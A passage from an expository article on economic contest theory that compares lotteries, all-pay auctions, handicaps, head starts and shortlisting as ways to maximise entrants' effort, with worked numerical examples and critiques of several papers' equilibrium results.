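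The best exponent produces more total effort than the all-pay auction in both columns. Epstein, Mealem and Nitzan (2012), in *Lotteries vs. All-Pay Auctions in Fair and Biased Contests*, prove that for any two unequal entrants, however small the gap between them, some exponent below 2 produces more effort than the all-pay auction. Total effort is then also certain, whereas in an all-pay auction it varies from one play to the next, so a risk-averse organiser has another reason to prefer some luck.

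The last row covers every exponent from 2 upwards because of a result by Alcalde and Dahm (2010). They showed that once $r$ reaches 2, there is an equilibrium with the same average efforts, chances of winning and payoffs as the all-pay auction. Wang's version of the argument starts from a contest between two entrants who both value the prize at 20 and who, on average, spend all of it. Now A replaces one of them and copies that entrant's strategy. B faces the same opposition as before and still expects to gain nothing, so B is content to compete only 40% of the time. Write $P(x)$ for the chance that A beats B with an effort of $x$ when B does compete. A's payoff is

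$$50\,\bigl(0.4\,P(x) + 0.6\bigr) - x = \bigl(20\,P(x) - x\bigr) + 30.$$

The bracket on the right is the payoff of someone who values the prize at 20. A therefore has the same best choices as that person and receives 30 more. Average efforts are 10 for A and 4 for B, as in the all-pay auction. According to Sahm, every equilibrium with $r$ above 2 has these averages. So the exclusion principle doesn't require perfect judging. At $r = 2$, an entrant who makes twice a single rival's effort still loses one time in five.

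More luck also makes the ablest entrant less likely to win. Against B alone, A wins 71% of the time at $r = 1$, 77% at $r = 1.30$, where total effort is highest, and 80% from $r = 2$ upwards. Maximising total effort therefore lowers A's chance of winning by only about three percentage points here, while banning A lowers it from 80% to zero. Sahm also considers an organiser who cares about the winner's effort, and finds that the best exponent is again below 2, though never lower than the one that maximises total effort.

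Wang suggests that sports bodies may tolerate inaccuracy partly to encourage effort. In 1976 FIFA, football's governing body, replaced replays with penalty shootouts, whose results are closer to random. Gymnasts get one attempt on the balance beam, where even the best sometimes fall. Wang accepts that such rules have plenty of other explanations, so these examples are only suggestive.

### Where a ban begins to help

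A ban on A lowers total effort at $r = 1$ and raises it at $r = 2$, so the effect changes sign somewhere in between. *On the Exclusion Principle in Tullock Contests* (Chen, Tseng and colleagues, 2020) studies exclusion in this family of contests. Exponents between 1 and 2 are hard to analyze because a pure equilibrium may not exist. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) presents algorithms that determine whether one does, and they run quickly when only a few entrants have exponents in that range.

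The running example is easier, because C can stay out. Once $r$ reaches 1.30, A's effort leaves B with an expected gain of zero. C values the prize less than B does and would have to beat both of them, so C would lose by making any effort. The two-entrant formulas then give total effort both with A and without:

| Exponent $r$ | With A | Without A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.3 | 9.7 |
| 1.3 | 16.3 | 12.7 |
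| 1.5 | 14.8 | 14.6 |
| 1.75 | 14.1 | 17.0 |
| 2 or more | 14.0 | 18.5 |

The ban starts to help at an exponent of just over 1.5, where someone who makes twice a single rival's effort wins about 74% of the time. If effort is less decisive, the organiser does better by keeping A. If C's valuation were 16, the threshold would rise to about 1.65.

These figures are less firm than the ones for the lottery contest, because there can be more than one equilibrium. At $r = 1.5$ there is another in which C competes with A and B stays out. Total effort with A is then 13.9, and the ban already raises it. The organiser would also need to know $r$ quite accurately, since contests at 1.3 and 1.75 call for opposite decisions and might be hard to tell apart in practice. An organiser who can weight entrants' efforts has less need to decide whether to exclude anyone. According to *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction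 Contests*, the best weights make exclusion unnecessary even in an all-pay auction.

### When inequality lowers effort and when it doesn't

In the lottery contest, A discourages the others but still raises total effort. This fits Drugov and Ryvkin's argument that inequality doesn't always lower total effort. They sort contest models by what happens when two equal entrants both become more able by the same amount.

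In some models total effort then stays the same, because only the comparison between the entrants matters. In the usual models of this kind, inequality has a clear effect, but it can raise or lower total effort. Take a lottery contest in which ability multiplies effort and a unit of effort costs both entrants the same. Total effort is half the prize when they are equally able and 44% of it when one is twice as able as the other. Both entrants cut their effort, which fits the usual account of discouragement. Drugov and Ryvkin know of only one other widely used model in which both do so, a close variant of this one.

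In their counterexample, luck is evenly spread and the cost of effort rises with its square. Two equal entrants each make an effort of 1. If one is $\tau$ times as able as the other, the stronger makes an effort of $\tau$ and the weaker $1/\tau$, which always add up to more than 2. But the formula works only until $\tau$ reaches about 1.13, beyond which it would give the stronger entrant a chance of winning above 100%. Up to that point, total effort rises by less than 1%. The example refutes a general law, but the gain is too small to give an organiser a reason to seek out unequal entrants.

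In other models, such as those where ability means a higher valuation, total effort rises when both entrants become more able. The effect of inequality then depends on what stays fixed as the gap widens, as Barbieri and Serena (2022) also note in *Biasing Dynamic Contests Between Ex-Ante Symmetric Players*. For example, total effort is 10 when the valuations are 20 and 20, and also when they are 30 and 15, which are further apart but higher on average.

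Drugov and Ryvkin suggest splitting any change into a shift in the average and a change in the spread around it. The same split, applied to the all-pay auction, explains why it responds so differently to a ban. Leave C aside while A is present, so that the ban in effect replaces A with C:

| Entrants | Lottery contest | All-pay auction |
|---|---|---|
| Two at 35 | 17.5 | 35.0 |
| A (50) and B (20), average 35 | 14.3 | 14.0 |
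| Two at 19.5 | 9.8 | 19.5 |
| B (20) and C (19), average 19.5 | 9.7 | 18.5 |

In the lottery contest, the gap between A and B reduces total effort by only 3.2 units, while the drop in average valuation from 35 to 19.5 reduces it by about 7.8, so closing the gap can't make up for losing A's ability. In the all-pay auction, the gap between A and B reduces total effort by 21 units and the gap between B and C reduces it by 1, so the ban adds back 20. The lower average valuation takes away 15.5, so total effort rises by 4.5.

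## Theory: handicapping strong entrants instead of excluding them

Banning A makes the contest closer but loses all of A's effort, whereas a handicap can make it closer while A still competes. The organiser counts A's effort at less than its full value, or everyone else's at more, so A has to work harder for the same chance of winning.

Many organisers already handicap strong entrants or favour weak ones. Golf clubs adjust the scores of strong players, and governments often favour small firms when they compare bids. *Optimal Favoritism in All-Pay Auctions and Lottery Contests* (Franke, Leininger and Wasser, 2018) mentions a Canadian research programme that both gives more weight to junior scientists' proposals and starts researchers with an excellent record on extra points.

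Both devices fit into the share-based success function. If entrant $i$ has a weight $w_i$ and a head start $b_i$, the chance of winning is

$$p_i = \frac{w_i x_i^r + b_i}{\sum_j \left(w_j x_j^r + b_j\right)}.$$

A weight has no effect for an entrant who makes no effort, whereas a head start helps even then. A ban is the extreme case in which both are zero. *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Contests* points out that earlier models of exclusion in effect let the organiser choose only between weights of 0 and 1.

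### Choosing the chances first

With three or more unequal entrants, there is usually no formula for how much effort each will make under a given set of weights, so finding the best weights by comparing total effort under each possible set quickly becomes impractical. Fu and Wu found a way to avoid this problem.

Without head starts, the equation for an entrant's effort in the basic model, $x_i = r\,p_i(1-p_i)\,v_i$, still holds when efforts are weighted. A 1% increase in effort raises weighted effort by 1% at any weight, so the weight affects effort only by changing the entrant's chance of winning. If B has a 30% chance, B makes the same effort whether that chance comes from a favorable weight or from weak rivals.

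Fu and Wu also prove that, for any list of chances that adds up to 1, some set of weights produces it in equilibrium. The organiser can therefore choose the chances first, as if dividing up a cake, and work out the weights afterwards from

$$w_i = \frac{p_i}{x_i^r}.$$

Each weighted effort then equals the intended chance. In the share-based contests here, the proof covers exponents up to 1.

### The best weights in a lottery contest

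At $r = 1$, the organiser wants to maximise

$$X = \sum_i v_i\,p_i(1-p_i).$$

Giving entrant $i$ slightly more chance changes their effort by $v_i(1-2p_i)$ per unit of chance. At the best division this number has to be the same for every active entrant, since otherwise the organiser could gain by moving some chance from one to another. Call the common value $\lambda$. Then

$$p_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{v_i}\right), \qquad \lambda = \frac{k-2}{\sum 1/v_i},$$

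where $k$ is the number of active entrants and the sum runs over them. For A, B and C, $\lambda$ is about 8.15. The table compares the result with the unweighted lottery contest.

| Entrant | Chance, no weights | Effort, no weights | Chance, best weights | Effort, best weights | Weight relative to A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (50) | 67% | 11.0 | 42% | 12.2 | 1 |
| B (20) | 18% | 3.0 | 30% | 4.2 | 2.07 |
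| C (19) | 14% | 2.3 | 29% | 3.9 | 2.14 |
| Total | | 16.3 | | 20.2 | |

Everyone works harder, including A, because a 42% chance of winning is closer to one half than a 67% chance. Giving each entrant a one-third chance would produce a total effort of 19.8, slightly less than the best weights produce. If the organiser kept only A and B, the best weights would give each an even chance, and total effort would be 17.5.

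The advantage over an unweighted contest grows with A's strength. If A valued the prize at 500, total effort would be 19.2 without weights and about 132 with the best weights, of which A would contribute about 125. Those weights would have to count B's and C's efforts each 17 or 18 times as much as A's, which might be hard to defend to A.

### Who stays in the contest

The same calculation shows whom to leave out. Giving a small chance of winning to someone who has none would raise their effort by about $v_i$ units per unit of chance. A fourth entrant therefore belongs in the contest if their valuation is above 8.15, compared with 16.3 without weights. A fourth entrant with a valuation of 15 would get a chance of about 15% and raise total effort to 20.7. One with a valuation of 8 would get a weight of zero.

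When an organiser can set weights, exclusion starts with the weakest entrants, which is the reverse of the exclusion principle. Fu and Wu prove this result for a wide range of aims besides total effort. If the organiser left A out and kept C in, giving C's chance of winning to A would raise total effort, because A works harder than C for the same chance.

At least three entrants stay active whenever three are available. Franke, Kanzow and colleagues (2013) established this for the lottery contest in *Effort maximization in asymmetric contest games with heterogeneous contestants*, and Fu and Wu extended it. When two entrants each have an even chance of winning, shifting a little of that chance to a third barely reduces their effort, since $p(1-p)$ is flat at its peak, and the third entrant starts to exert effort. The gain can be tiny, though. If C's valuation were 1, C would get a 3% chance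 and total effort would rise from 17.5 to 17.52.

With three or more entrants, no entrant's chance of winning should reach one half. In the unweighted contest A wins 67% of the time, but A would make the same effort with a 33% chance. The organiser could then divide the other 35 percentage points between B and C.

Fu and Wu show that an organiser who wants the winner's effort to be high should use different weights, which keep only the two strongest entrants and let the stronger one win more often. Here A would win about 60% of the time and B about 40%. The winner's effort would average 9.1, compared with 8.3 in the unweighted contest and 7.4 under the weights that maximise total effort. A sponsor who uses only the winning work can therefore do worse with a handicap chosen to maximise total effort than with no handicap.

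### When the best weights favour the strong

Fu and Wu show that the best weights do not always favour the weak. As $r$ falls below 1, the best chances of winning stay the same, but the weights that produce them change. When luck matters a lot, A's extra effort gives only a small advantage, and A's chance without weighting may be lower than the organiser wants, so the best weights may favour A.

At $r = 0.25$, for example, A would win about 39% of the time without weights. To raise this to 42%, the organiser has to count A's effort slightly more generously than B's or C's. In the running example, the organiser has to favour A in this way whenever $r$ is below about 0.32. But at $r = 0.25$ the weights raise total effort by only about 0.2%, so an organiser could reasonably skip them in a contest with that much luck.

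The most favoured entrant can also be someone in the middle. Fu and Wu give an example with ten entrants whose valuations run from 2.9 down to 2.0. The largest weight goes to the weakest entrant at $r = 1$, the seventh-strongest at $r = 0.9$ and the strongest at $r = 0.4$. With a different success function, they find that the optimal chances of winning can be in reverse order of strength, so that the strongest of the ten is the least likely to win. This happens when a higher chance of winning motivates a strong entrant less than a weak one.

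### Weights in an all-pay auction

Weights raise total effort much more in an all-pay auction, where the highest weighted effort wins. Suppose B's effort counts 2.5 times as much as A's. B is willing to make an effort of up to 20, which counts as 50, and 50 is also the most that A would do. The two then compete as equals. Each wins half the time and neither expects to gain. A's effort averages 25 and B's averages 10, for a total of 35. *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Contests* proves that no other weights can beat this, and that the best total is always

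$$\frac{v_1+v_2}{2}.$$

C stays out here, although the best weights in the lottery contest bring C in. When nobody expects to gain, each entrant's average effort equals their valuation multiplied by their chance of winning. Any chance of winning that C took from A would therefore replace effort at a rate of 50 with effort at a rate of 19, and taking it from B would also lose a little. The lottery contest can include a third entrant with almost no loss of effort because its peak is flat, but this contest has no such peak. If the organiser put all three on exactly equal terms and they behaved alike, total effort would be 29.7.

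The organiser also should not let A win more than half the time, because the lighter handicap this requires would leave A with a gain that could have gone into effort.

| Rule | Total, lottery contest | Total, all-pay auction |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone competes, no weights | 16.3 | 14.0 |
| A is banned | 9.7 | 18.5 |
| A is banned, best weights for B and C | 9.8 | 19.5 |
| Everyone may compete, best weights | 20.2 | 35.0 |

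The exclusion principle therefore depends on the organiser having no option between full admission and a ban. With weights, the organiser gets nearly twice as much effort as from a ban, and A still wins half the time. Compared with the open all-pay auction, the handicap lowers A's expected gain by 30 but raises total effort by only 21. The other 9 is lost because B, who values the prize less, wins it more often.

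*Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Contests* also proves that the best weighted all-pay auction produces more effort than the best weighted lottery contest, however unequal the entrants are. That comparison fixes the exponent at 1. Epstein and colleagues let the organiser choose the exponent as well, and find that with two entrants the best share-based contest does at least as well as the all-pay auction. For instance, with A and B on equal terms at $r = 2$, A always makes an effort of 25 and B an effort of 10, so the total is again 35.

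### Head starts

Head starts are a poor tool in a lottery contest, because the favoured entrant can use the free points in place of effort. Fu and Wu prove that an organiser who can set weights gains nothing by adding head starts. Franke and colleagues find that an organiser who can use only head starts should give none unless a quarter of the strongest entrant's valuation exceeds total effort in the open contest. In the running example, a quarter of that valuation is 12.5 and total effort in the open contest is 16.3, so the organiser should give none.

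If A's valuation were 500, the organiser would give B and C head starts that add up to 125, and A would make an effort of 125, which would win half the time. That is a good total, but B and C would make no effort, so A would be competing only against their head starts.

In an all-pay auction, by contrast, head starts raise more total effort than weights do. The margin rule described earlier, which is a head start for everyone except A, produces a total of about 44. Franke and colleagues show that combining head starts with weights can bring the total as close to 50 as the organiser likes. The organiser gives one rival a head start of nearly 50 and almost no reward for further effort, so A must beat the head start to win. They compare this to a take-it-or-leave-it offer to A, which makes it much like the blunter rule that Gale and Stegeman set aside.

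### What can go wrong

All these calculations assume that the organiser knows how strong everyone is. Mealem and Nitzan, in *Discrimination in Contests*, state this as a basic assumption of the models they survey. If the organiser guesses wrong, weights can reduce total effort. Suppose the organiser of a lottery contest sets the weights as if A valued the prize at 50, when A really values it at 30. A then wins only 19% of the time, and total effort is 14.0, less than the 14.7 that the three would produce without weights.

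A cruder rule is safer in an all-pay auction. The organiser could multiply everyone's effort except A's by 2.5 when scoring the contest. If A's valuation is 50, A and B compete as equals, C stays out and total effort is 35, as before. If A's valuation is really 60, the total is still 33.3. If it is only 30, A drops out, and B and C produce a total of 18.5, the same as after a ban. In this example, an organiser who can identify the strongest entrant risks very little by trying a handicap instead of a ban.

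Weights, like the margin rule, need a numerical scale for effort, because a judge who only ranks the entries can't multiply B's effort by two and a half.

Entrants may also hide their ability, since a strong entrant like A escapes the handicap if the organiser mistakes them for another B. The best weights reduce A's expected gain from 22.7 to 8.8 in the lottery contest and from 30 to zero in the all-pay auction. A ban reduces it to zero in both, so it gives A at least as strong a reason to hide. But a handicap also rewards small deceptions, because its size depends on how strong A appears. A golfer whose handicap comes from past scores has a reason to play badly before an important tournament.

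Unequal rules may also be unlawful. The University of Michigan used to give minority applicants a head start of 20 points out of 150, an example that Franke and colleagues cite. The US Supreme Court struck that rule down in 2003. The rule was based on race, so the decision doesn't show that a handicap based on measured ability would be unlawful, but an organiser would want legal advice before using one.

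Mealem and Nitzan consider it legally easier to change what each entrant would win than to change how their efforts count. The organiser lowers the prize if A wins and raises it by the same amount if B wins, so the expected cost stays the same. In a lottery contest between A and B alone, this could bring both valuations to 35 and total effort to 17.5, as much as the best weights would give.

However, this works only if A's advantage comes from wanting the prize more. If A is instead a faster worker competing for the same 1,000 dollars, equalising the two valuations means offering A about 571 dollars and B about 1,429. Both valuations then come to 28.6 units of work, and total effort is 14.3, no more than A and B would produce with equal prizes. Money moved to the slower worker buys less work, which cancels the benefit of a closer contest.

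Resentment is harder to assess because the entrants in these models care only about the prize and their own effort. In the weighted all-pay auction, A can do twice as much work as B and still lose. Real entrants might accept that in golf, where handicaps are familiar, but refuse to return to a research competition that used them.

### Rules that treat everyone alike

An organiser who may not treat entrants differently by name can still choose a rule that affects strong and weak ones differently. *Contest Design with Interim Types* studies an organiser who knows the entrants' strengths but may not use them to discriminate, and who must always award the whole prize. With two entrants, the best contest is one of two familiar kinds, one of which is an all-pay auction with a cap on effort. For A and B, the cap described earlier brings total effort to almost 20, far less than the 35 that weights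 produce.

Thomas, an economist at Northwestern University, models workers who differ in how good they are at promoting themselves. In the contest that is best for the organiser, the better self-promoter can expect a smaller prize, even though the rules are the same for everyone. Thomas calls this covert discrimination.

The organiser can also split the contest into several battles and require a clear lead to win the whole prize. Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, consider two unequal entrants who compete in several battles at the same time, as presidential candidates do across US states. The organiser may base the prize only on how many battles each entrant wins. They find that, if luck plays a large enough part in each battle, the best rule gives the whole prize to whoever wins by a set margin and otherwise splits it equally. The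 weaker entrant can then get half the prize without winning most of the battles, while the stronger one must win by the set margin to get all of it.

The best margin widens as the entrants become more unequal, but only a very large gap justifies requiring more than a simple majority. With three battles and an exponent of 0.5 in each, Fan and colleagues' formula implies that requiring a clean sweep produces more effort only when one entrant is at least about 14 times as able as the other. A is only 2.5 times as able as B, so the best rule of this kind for them gives the whole prize to whoever wins two of the three battles.

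## Theory: shortlisting when abilities are private

In the contests described so far, B and C hold back because they know how strong A is. In many real contests, entrants know their own ability but can only guess at their rivals'. A strong entrant then discourages rivals much less, which removes most of the case for excluding the strongest.

Organisers who limit entry to such contests usually admit only the most able applicants, which is called shortlisting. For example, Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, invites about 7% of its applicants to interview after reading a short form, according to *Restricting Entries to All-Pay Contests* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022). Theorists disagree about whether shortlisting raises effort, mainly because they differ on what entrants can infer from being admitted.

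### Playing by beliefs

The standard model comes from *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2000). Each entrant's ability is drawn independently from a distribution that everyone knows, but only the entrant knows the result. The entrant with the highest effort always wins. As before, a valuation $v$ can stand for ability. An equilibrium is now a rule $b(v)$ that gives an effort for every valuation, such that no entrant gains by departing from it while the others follow it. Entrants don't need to randomise, because their rivals already can't predict their efforts.

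Suppose there are three entrants, whose valuations are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An entrant with valuation $v$ could make the effort that the rule gives for some other valuation $t$. They would win if both rivals were below $t$, which has probability $t^2$, so their payoff would be

$$v\,t^2 - b(t).$$

The rule is stable only if the best choice of $t$ is $v$ itself. This requires $b'(v) = 2v^2$, so $b(v) = 2v^3/3$. Someone with a valuation of 0.5 makes an effort of 0.083 and wins 25% of the time.

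Total effort averages 0.5, the same as the average second-highest valuation, and the highest of the three efforts averages 0.33. In an ordinary auction with rising bids, bidding stops when the second-strongest bidder drops out, so the price equals the second-highest valuation. The payoff equivalence theorem implies that the all-pay auction raises the same amount on average, because in both auctions the strongest bidder always wins and a bidder with the lowest possible valuation expects to gain nothing.

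Total effort therefore rises with the number of entrants. In the example it is 0.33 with two entrants, 0.5 with three and 0.82 with ten. Adding the third entrant makes people with valuations above 0.75 work harder and everyone else work less.

If the organiser could identify the ablest of the three entrants, ban them and announce how able they were, total effort would fall by half to 0.25, the average of the lowest valuation. *On the “Exclusion Principle” in all-pay auctions with incomplete information* adds that an organiser who wants the highest single effort may still have a reason to exclude people.

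### Dividing the prize and dividing the field

In 1902 the statistician Francis Galton asked how to divide £100 between a first and a second prize, and suggested a ratio of three to one, but didn't say what the organiser wanted. Moldovanu and Sela show that an organiser who wants the most total effort should put the whole sum into the first prize if each extra unit of effort is no harder for an entrant than the last. In the three-entrant example, splitting the money into two equal prizes cuts total effort from 0.5 to 0.25.

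A second prize encourages entrants of middling ability, who are more likely to come second than first. But it makes the most able work less, because coming second is no longer so bad. If each extra unit of effort is as hard as the last, the effort lost from the most able always exceeds the effort gained from those in the middle. If each extra unit is harder than the last, the most able would have added less anyway, and several prizes may be best.

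Moldovanu and Sela (2004), in *Contest Architecture*, then asked whether to split the entrants into groups. If the marginal cost of effort is constant, a single contest with everyone in it maximizes total effort, and a knockout with one prize for the final winner does equally well. If the aim is instead to maximize the highest individual effort, and there are enough entrants, the best design is two divisions with a final between their winners.

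Splitting the field helps only if a final follows, because both finalists then know that they face someone who has beaten a large field. With very many entrants, the winner's effort in the final averages two-thirds of the highest possible valuation, compared with half for the top effort in one big contest.

### What entrants learn from being admitted

In a knockout, entrants must exert effort in an earlier round to become finalists. Shortlisting skips that round because the organiser judges ability from past results or application forms and admits the best few. In *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) assume that admitted entrants learn only that they are among the best $m$ of $n$ registrants. Entrants don't learn the cut-off, the ability of the best person turned away.

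If the organiser admits the best two of the same three people, someone admitted with a valuation of 0.5 expects the remaining rival's valuation to be 0.61 on average, up from 0.50 for each rival before the shortlist. But their own chance of winning rises too, because they have one fewer rival and know that they are not the weakest of the three. Before the shortlist, they had a 25% chance of being the best and a 75% chance of being admitted, so once admitted, their chance of winning is 25/75, or 33%.

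The same division gives the effort rule. If an entrant with valuation $v$ imitates someone with a lower valuation $t$, their chance of winning is

$$\frac{t^2}{2v - v^2},$$

where the bottom line is the chance that someone with valuation $v$ makes the shortlist. Since this is never more than 1, effort now has a larger effect on the chance of winning, and everyone who gets in works harder. The entrant at 0.5 raises their effort from 0.083 to 0.151. Total effort rises from 0.5 to 0.62, even though only two people are competing.

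A shorter shortlist is harder to get onto, which strengthens the effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that, with the prizes held fixed, once a shortlist has one more person than there are prizes, admitting anyone else lowers the effort of everyone already on it. To get the highest individual effort, they recommend two entrants and one prize. Total effort doesn't necessarily fall as the shortlist grows, because more people are working. When many people register, they put the best shortlist size for total effort at no more than about 31.6% of registrants, with equal prizes for everyone admitted except whoever finishes last.

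### The same shortlist, the opposite conclusion

Sun and colleagues model the same situation, also with a hidden cut-off, and conclude that shortlisting never raises anyone's effort and usually lowers it. They state this for any rank-based prizes, any distribution of abilities and any cost of effort. An organiser with enough room should therefore admit everybody.

The two papers disagree because of one factor in how entrants update their beliefs. Suppose you and one rival are admitted, and the rival is abler than you. The third person must then be weaker than you, which in the example has probability $v$. Liu and colleagues include this factor, while Sun and colleagues replace it with 1. Sun and colleagues correctly reason that anyone abler than you must be admitted if you are, but they leave out the evidence that your own admission gives about the others.

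The error reverses the result. The denominator of the fraction above becomes $2 - 2v + v^2$, which is never less than 1, so effort appears to have a smaller effect on the chance of winning. Someone with a valuation of 0.5 would conclude that getting onto the shortlist had cut their chance of winning from 25% to 20%. Making the shortlist can't lower that chance, because the best of three people is always among the best two.

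Even an entrant who held these beliefs would not follow the effort rule that Sun and colleagues derive from them. An entrant with a valuation of 0.5 would gain twice as much as they lost by trying slightly harder. So their finding is not evidence that shortlists discourage people. Sun and colleagues also argue that when the organiser shortlists entrants by first-round effort, there is no equilibrium in which abler entrants always work harder, but that proof relies on the same beliefs.

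The table compares the results for three registrants. Its last row is for a shortlist with an announced cut-off.

| Who competes | Total effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Best two, cut-off hidden | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Best two, cut-off hidden, with Sun and colleagues' beliefs | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Best two, cut-off announced | 0.50 | 0.35 |

### When a hidden cut-off leaves no equilibrium

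Liu and colleagues (2025) get the beliefs right, but they don't establish that the effort they derive is the entrant's best choice. They find the effort at which a little more would neither raise nor lower the entrant's expected payoff, then check only that this effort is never negative and rises with ability.

With three registrants and two places, the calculated effort is the best choice for every entrant. If abilities are uniformly distributed, it stops being the best choice for some entrants as soon as the organiser turns away two people. With four registrants and two places, an entrant with a valuation of 0.5 would make an effort of 0.162 for a 25% chance of winning, which is worth only 0.125 to them, so they would do better to make no effort. With five registrants, an entrant with the highest possible valuation, 1, would make an effort of 1.13 for a prize worth 1.

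The same problem undermines the advice about total effort. According to the paper, total effort under the best shortlist grows in proportion to the number of registrants, even though the prize money stays fixed. But entrants who are free to do nothing won't put in more effort, on average, than the prizes are worth to them. If ability is also limited, total effort can't grow without bound, so an organiser has no good reason to aim for a shortlist of 31.6% of registrants.

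A hidden cut-off can still raise effort, as the three-registrant case shows. But most real shortlists exclude most of the field, and in that case this theory doesn't reliably predict what entrants will do.

### Announcing the cut-off

The same five researchers fixed the problem a year later in *When Everyone Can Submit* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). They say that the earlier models often fail to guarantee an equilibrium. In their new model, the organiser announces the cut-off, and they prove that there is always exactly one equilibrium in which everyone follows the same rule.

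Announcing the cut-off makes entrants' beliefs about their rivals much simpler. When the cut-off is hidden, entrants can infer something about it from their own ability. An entrant with an ability of 0.3 knows that the cut-off is below 0.3, while one with an ability of 0.9 knows only that it is below 0.9, so the two have different beliefs about the same rival. Once everyone knows the cut-off, entrants can learn nothing more about their rivals from their own ability. Each rival is an independent draw from the part of the distribution above the cut-off.

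Call the cut-off $y$. In the example with two places, imitating someone with valuation $t$ wins with probability $(t-y)/(1-y)$. By the same steps as before,

$$b(v) = \frac{v^2 - y^2}{2(1-y)}.$$

For a given cut-off $y$, total effort averages $(1+2y)/3$, which is also the average valuation of the weaker of the two people admitted. The cut-off averages 0.25, so total effort averages 0.5, the same as in the open contest.

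With constant costs and any given number of registrants, total effort is the same for every shortlist of at least two people. Beliefs are again independent, so payoff equivalence applies, and total effort with a single prize equals the average second-highest valuation. The two ablest people are always on the shortlist, so adding others doesn't change total effort. This is also why banning the ablest entrant lowers total effort but banning the weakest doesn't.

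Shortlisting does change how the total is divided. With very many registrants, the ablest few are almost equal, and the top effort approaches

$$\frac{m}{2m-1}$$

of the highest possible valuation. That is 67% with two places, 60% with three and close to 50% with many. Cutting a large field to two therefore raises the highest effort by a third. The smaller the field, the smaller the gain. With uniform abilities it is 6% for three registrants, 21% for eight and 28% for twenty. Liu and colleagues also give a case with a limited number of registrants in which a longer shortlist is best.

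The organiser has to judge ability before the contest and will sometimes get it wrong. The 2026 paper simulates an organiser whose estimate of each person is 60% true ability and 40% random noise. This organiser sometimes turns away the ablest person, but the two-person contest still produces a higher top effort than the open one for all three ability distributions tested.

The result for total effort holds less generally, because it requires the marginal cost of effort to be constant. If the cost instead rises with the square of effort, as it might when people get tired, total effort in the three-registrant example is about 0.98 when everyone competes and 0.90 when only the best two do. Spreading the work over more people is better when each additional unit of effort is harder than the last.

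Liu and colleagues' practical reason for studying shortlists is that AI has made entering contests much easier. They report that the average level of competition rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, both in Kaggle's Playground Series of data-science competitions and in contests on Freelancer, where clients commission work such as designs. The timing fits their explanation, but it doesn't show that AI caused the rise. The Playground Series also consists of low-stakes practice competitions, so it is weak evidence about contests with large prizes.

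The result is still useful to an organiser who receives far more entries than anyone can read. If the marginal cost of effort is roughly constant, a shortlist with an announced cut-off saves most of the reviewing without reducing total effort.

### When entrants can tell who is strong

In the models so far, entrants look alike to each other before the contest. In practice, they often know something about their rivals, such as who is a professional and who is an amateur, but not exactly how good each one is.

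Suppose a professional's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2.5, and each of two amateurs' valuations is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The professional is then on average 2.5 times as strong as each amateur, the same ratio as between A and B.

| Who competes | Professional | Two amateurs together | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
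| Amateurs only | none | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Banning the professional lowers total effort by about 40%. If everyone knew the valuations were 2.5, 1 and 1, the ban would raise it from about 0.7 to 1. When valuations are private, the professional discourages the amateurs less, because the professional may be having a bad year. The amateurs also compete less fiercely after the ban, because neither knows how good the other is.

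A moderate gap may not discourage the weaker entrant. If an amateur faces one professional whose valuation can be as high as 1.4, the amateur works slightly harder than against another amateur. The amateur works less than against another amateur only when the professional's upper limit exceeds 2. When valuations are known, any such gap makes the weaker entrant work less.

These results depend on how uncertain the valuations are. If everyone knew that the professional's valuation was very close to 2.5 and the amateurs' were very close to 1, they would behave almost as if they knew the exact valuations, and a ban would again raise total effort. A contest between people with long public records is closer to that case than one between strangers.

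Bertoletti (2016), in *Reserve prices in all-pay auctions with incomplete information*, considers an organiser who knows only the distribution of each entrant's valuation, while the entrants know one another's valuations exactly. Preliminary results for entrants whose valuations come from different distributions suggest that the case for exclusion is weak when the organiser also sets a minimum effort.

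Organisers can also favour the weaker group instead of excluding the stronger. Kirkegaard (2008), in *Favoritism in Asymmetric Contests*, studies one strong and one weak contestant with private abilities in an all-pay auction. Giving the weak contestant a head start benefits the organiser, but reducing the strong contestant's score by a fixed percentage does not always do so. When valuations are known, the right percentage reduction always raises total effort in such a contest.

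In some contests where luck also matters, the exclusion principle can reverse, so that the weak entrant is the one to exclude. *Financial Constraints and Multivariate Incomplete Information in the Mixture Model of Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2023) models each entrant's performance as a draw from either a good distribution or a bad one, where effort raises the chance of the good one. For example, each entrant might have to hire a subcontractor, and those who search harder are more likely to find a good one.

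With two entrants, neither has any reason to respond to the other's effort. Suppose a good draw beats a bad one 80% of the time, and two draws of the same kind are evenly matched. Having a good draw instead of a bad one raises an entrant's chance of winning from 50% to 80% against a rival with a bad draw, and from 20% to 50% against a rival with a good draw. The gain is 30 percentage points either way, so the rival's effort doesn't change how much a good draw helps.

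A strong entrant therefore can't discourage a weak one in a two-person contest of this kind, and the stronger one works harder. With three entrants, each works less hard when a rival is more likely to get a good draw, so removing one can make the other two work harder. If removing an entrant raises total effort, the organiser should remove the weakest, because that keeps the two who will work hardest. This holds whether or not the entrants know one another's abilities.

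## Theory: sponsors who want the best result or many separate finds

Total effort is the right target when the losing work is useful too. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* gives the example of a client who combines several entrants' machine-learning classifiers into a stronger one. But many sponsors use one design and discard the rest. Similarly, a sponsor who pays for reports of software flaws gains little from a second report of the same flaw. These sponsors sometimes have good reason to limit entry, but the entrants worth excluding are usually the weak ones.

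### Research as a series of tries

As in the earlier example of a research prize, a research contest is a lottery contest if each unit of effort gives an entrant another try at an idea and the best idea wins. *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments* (Fullerton and McAfee, 1996) models firms that compete this way. If one try produces quality $x$ or less with probability $F(x)$, the best of $Z$ tries has quality $x$ or less with probability $F(x)^Z$.

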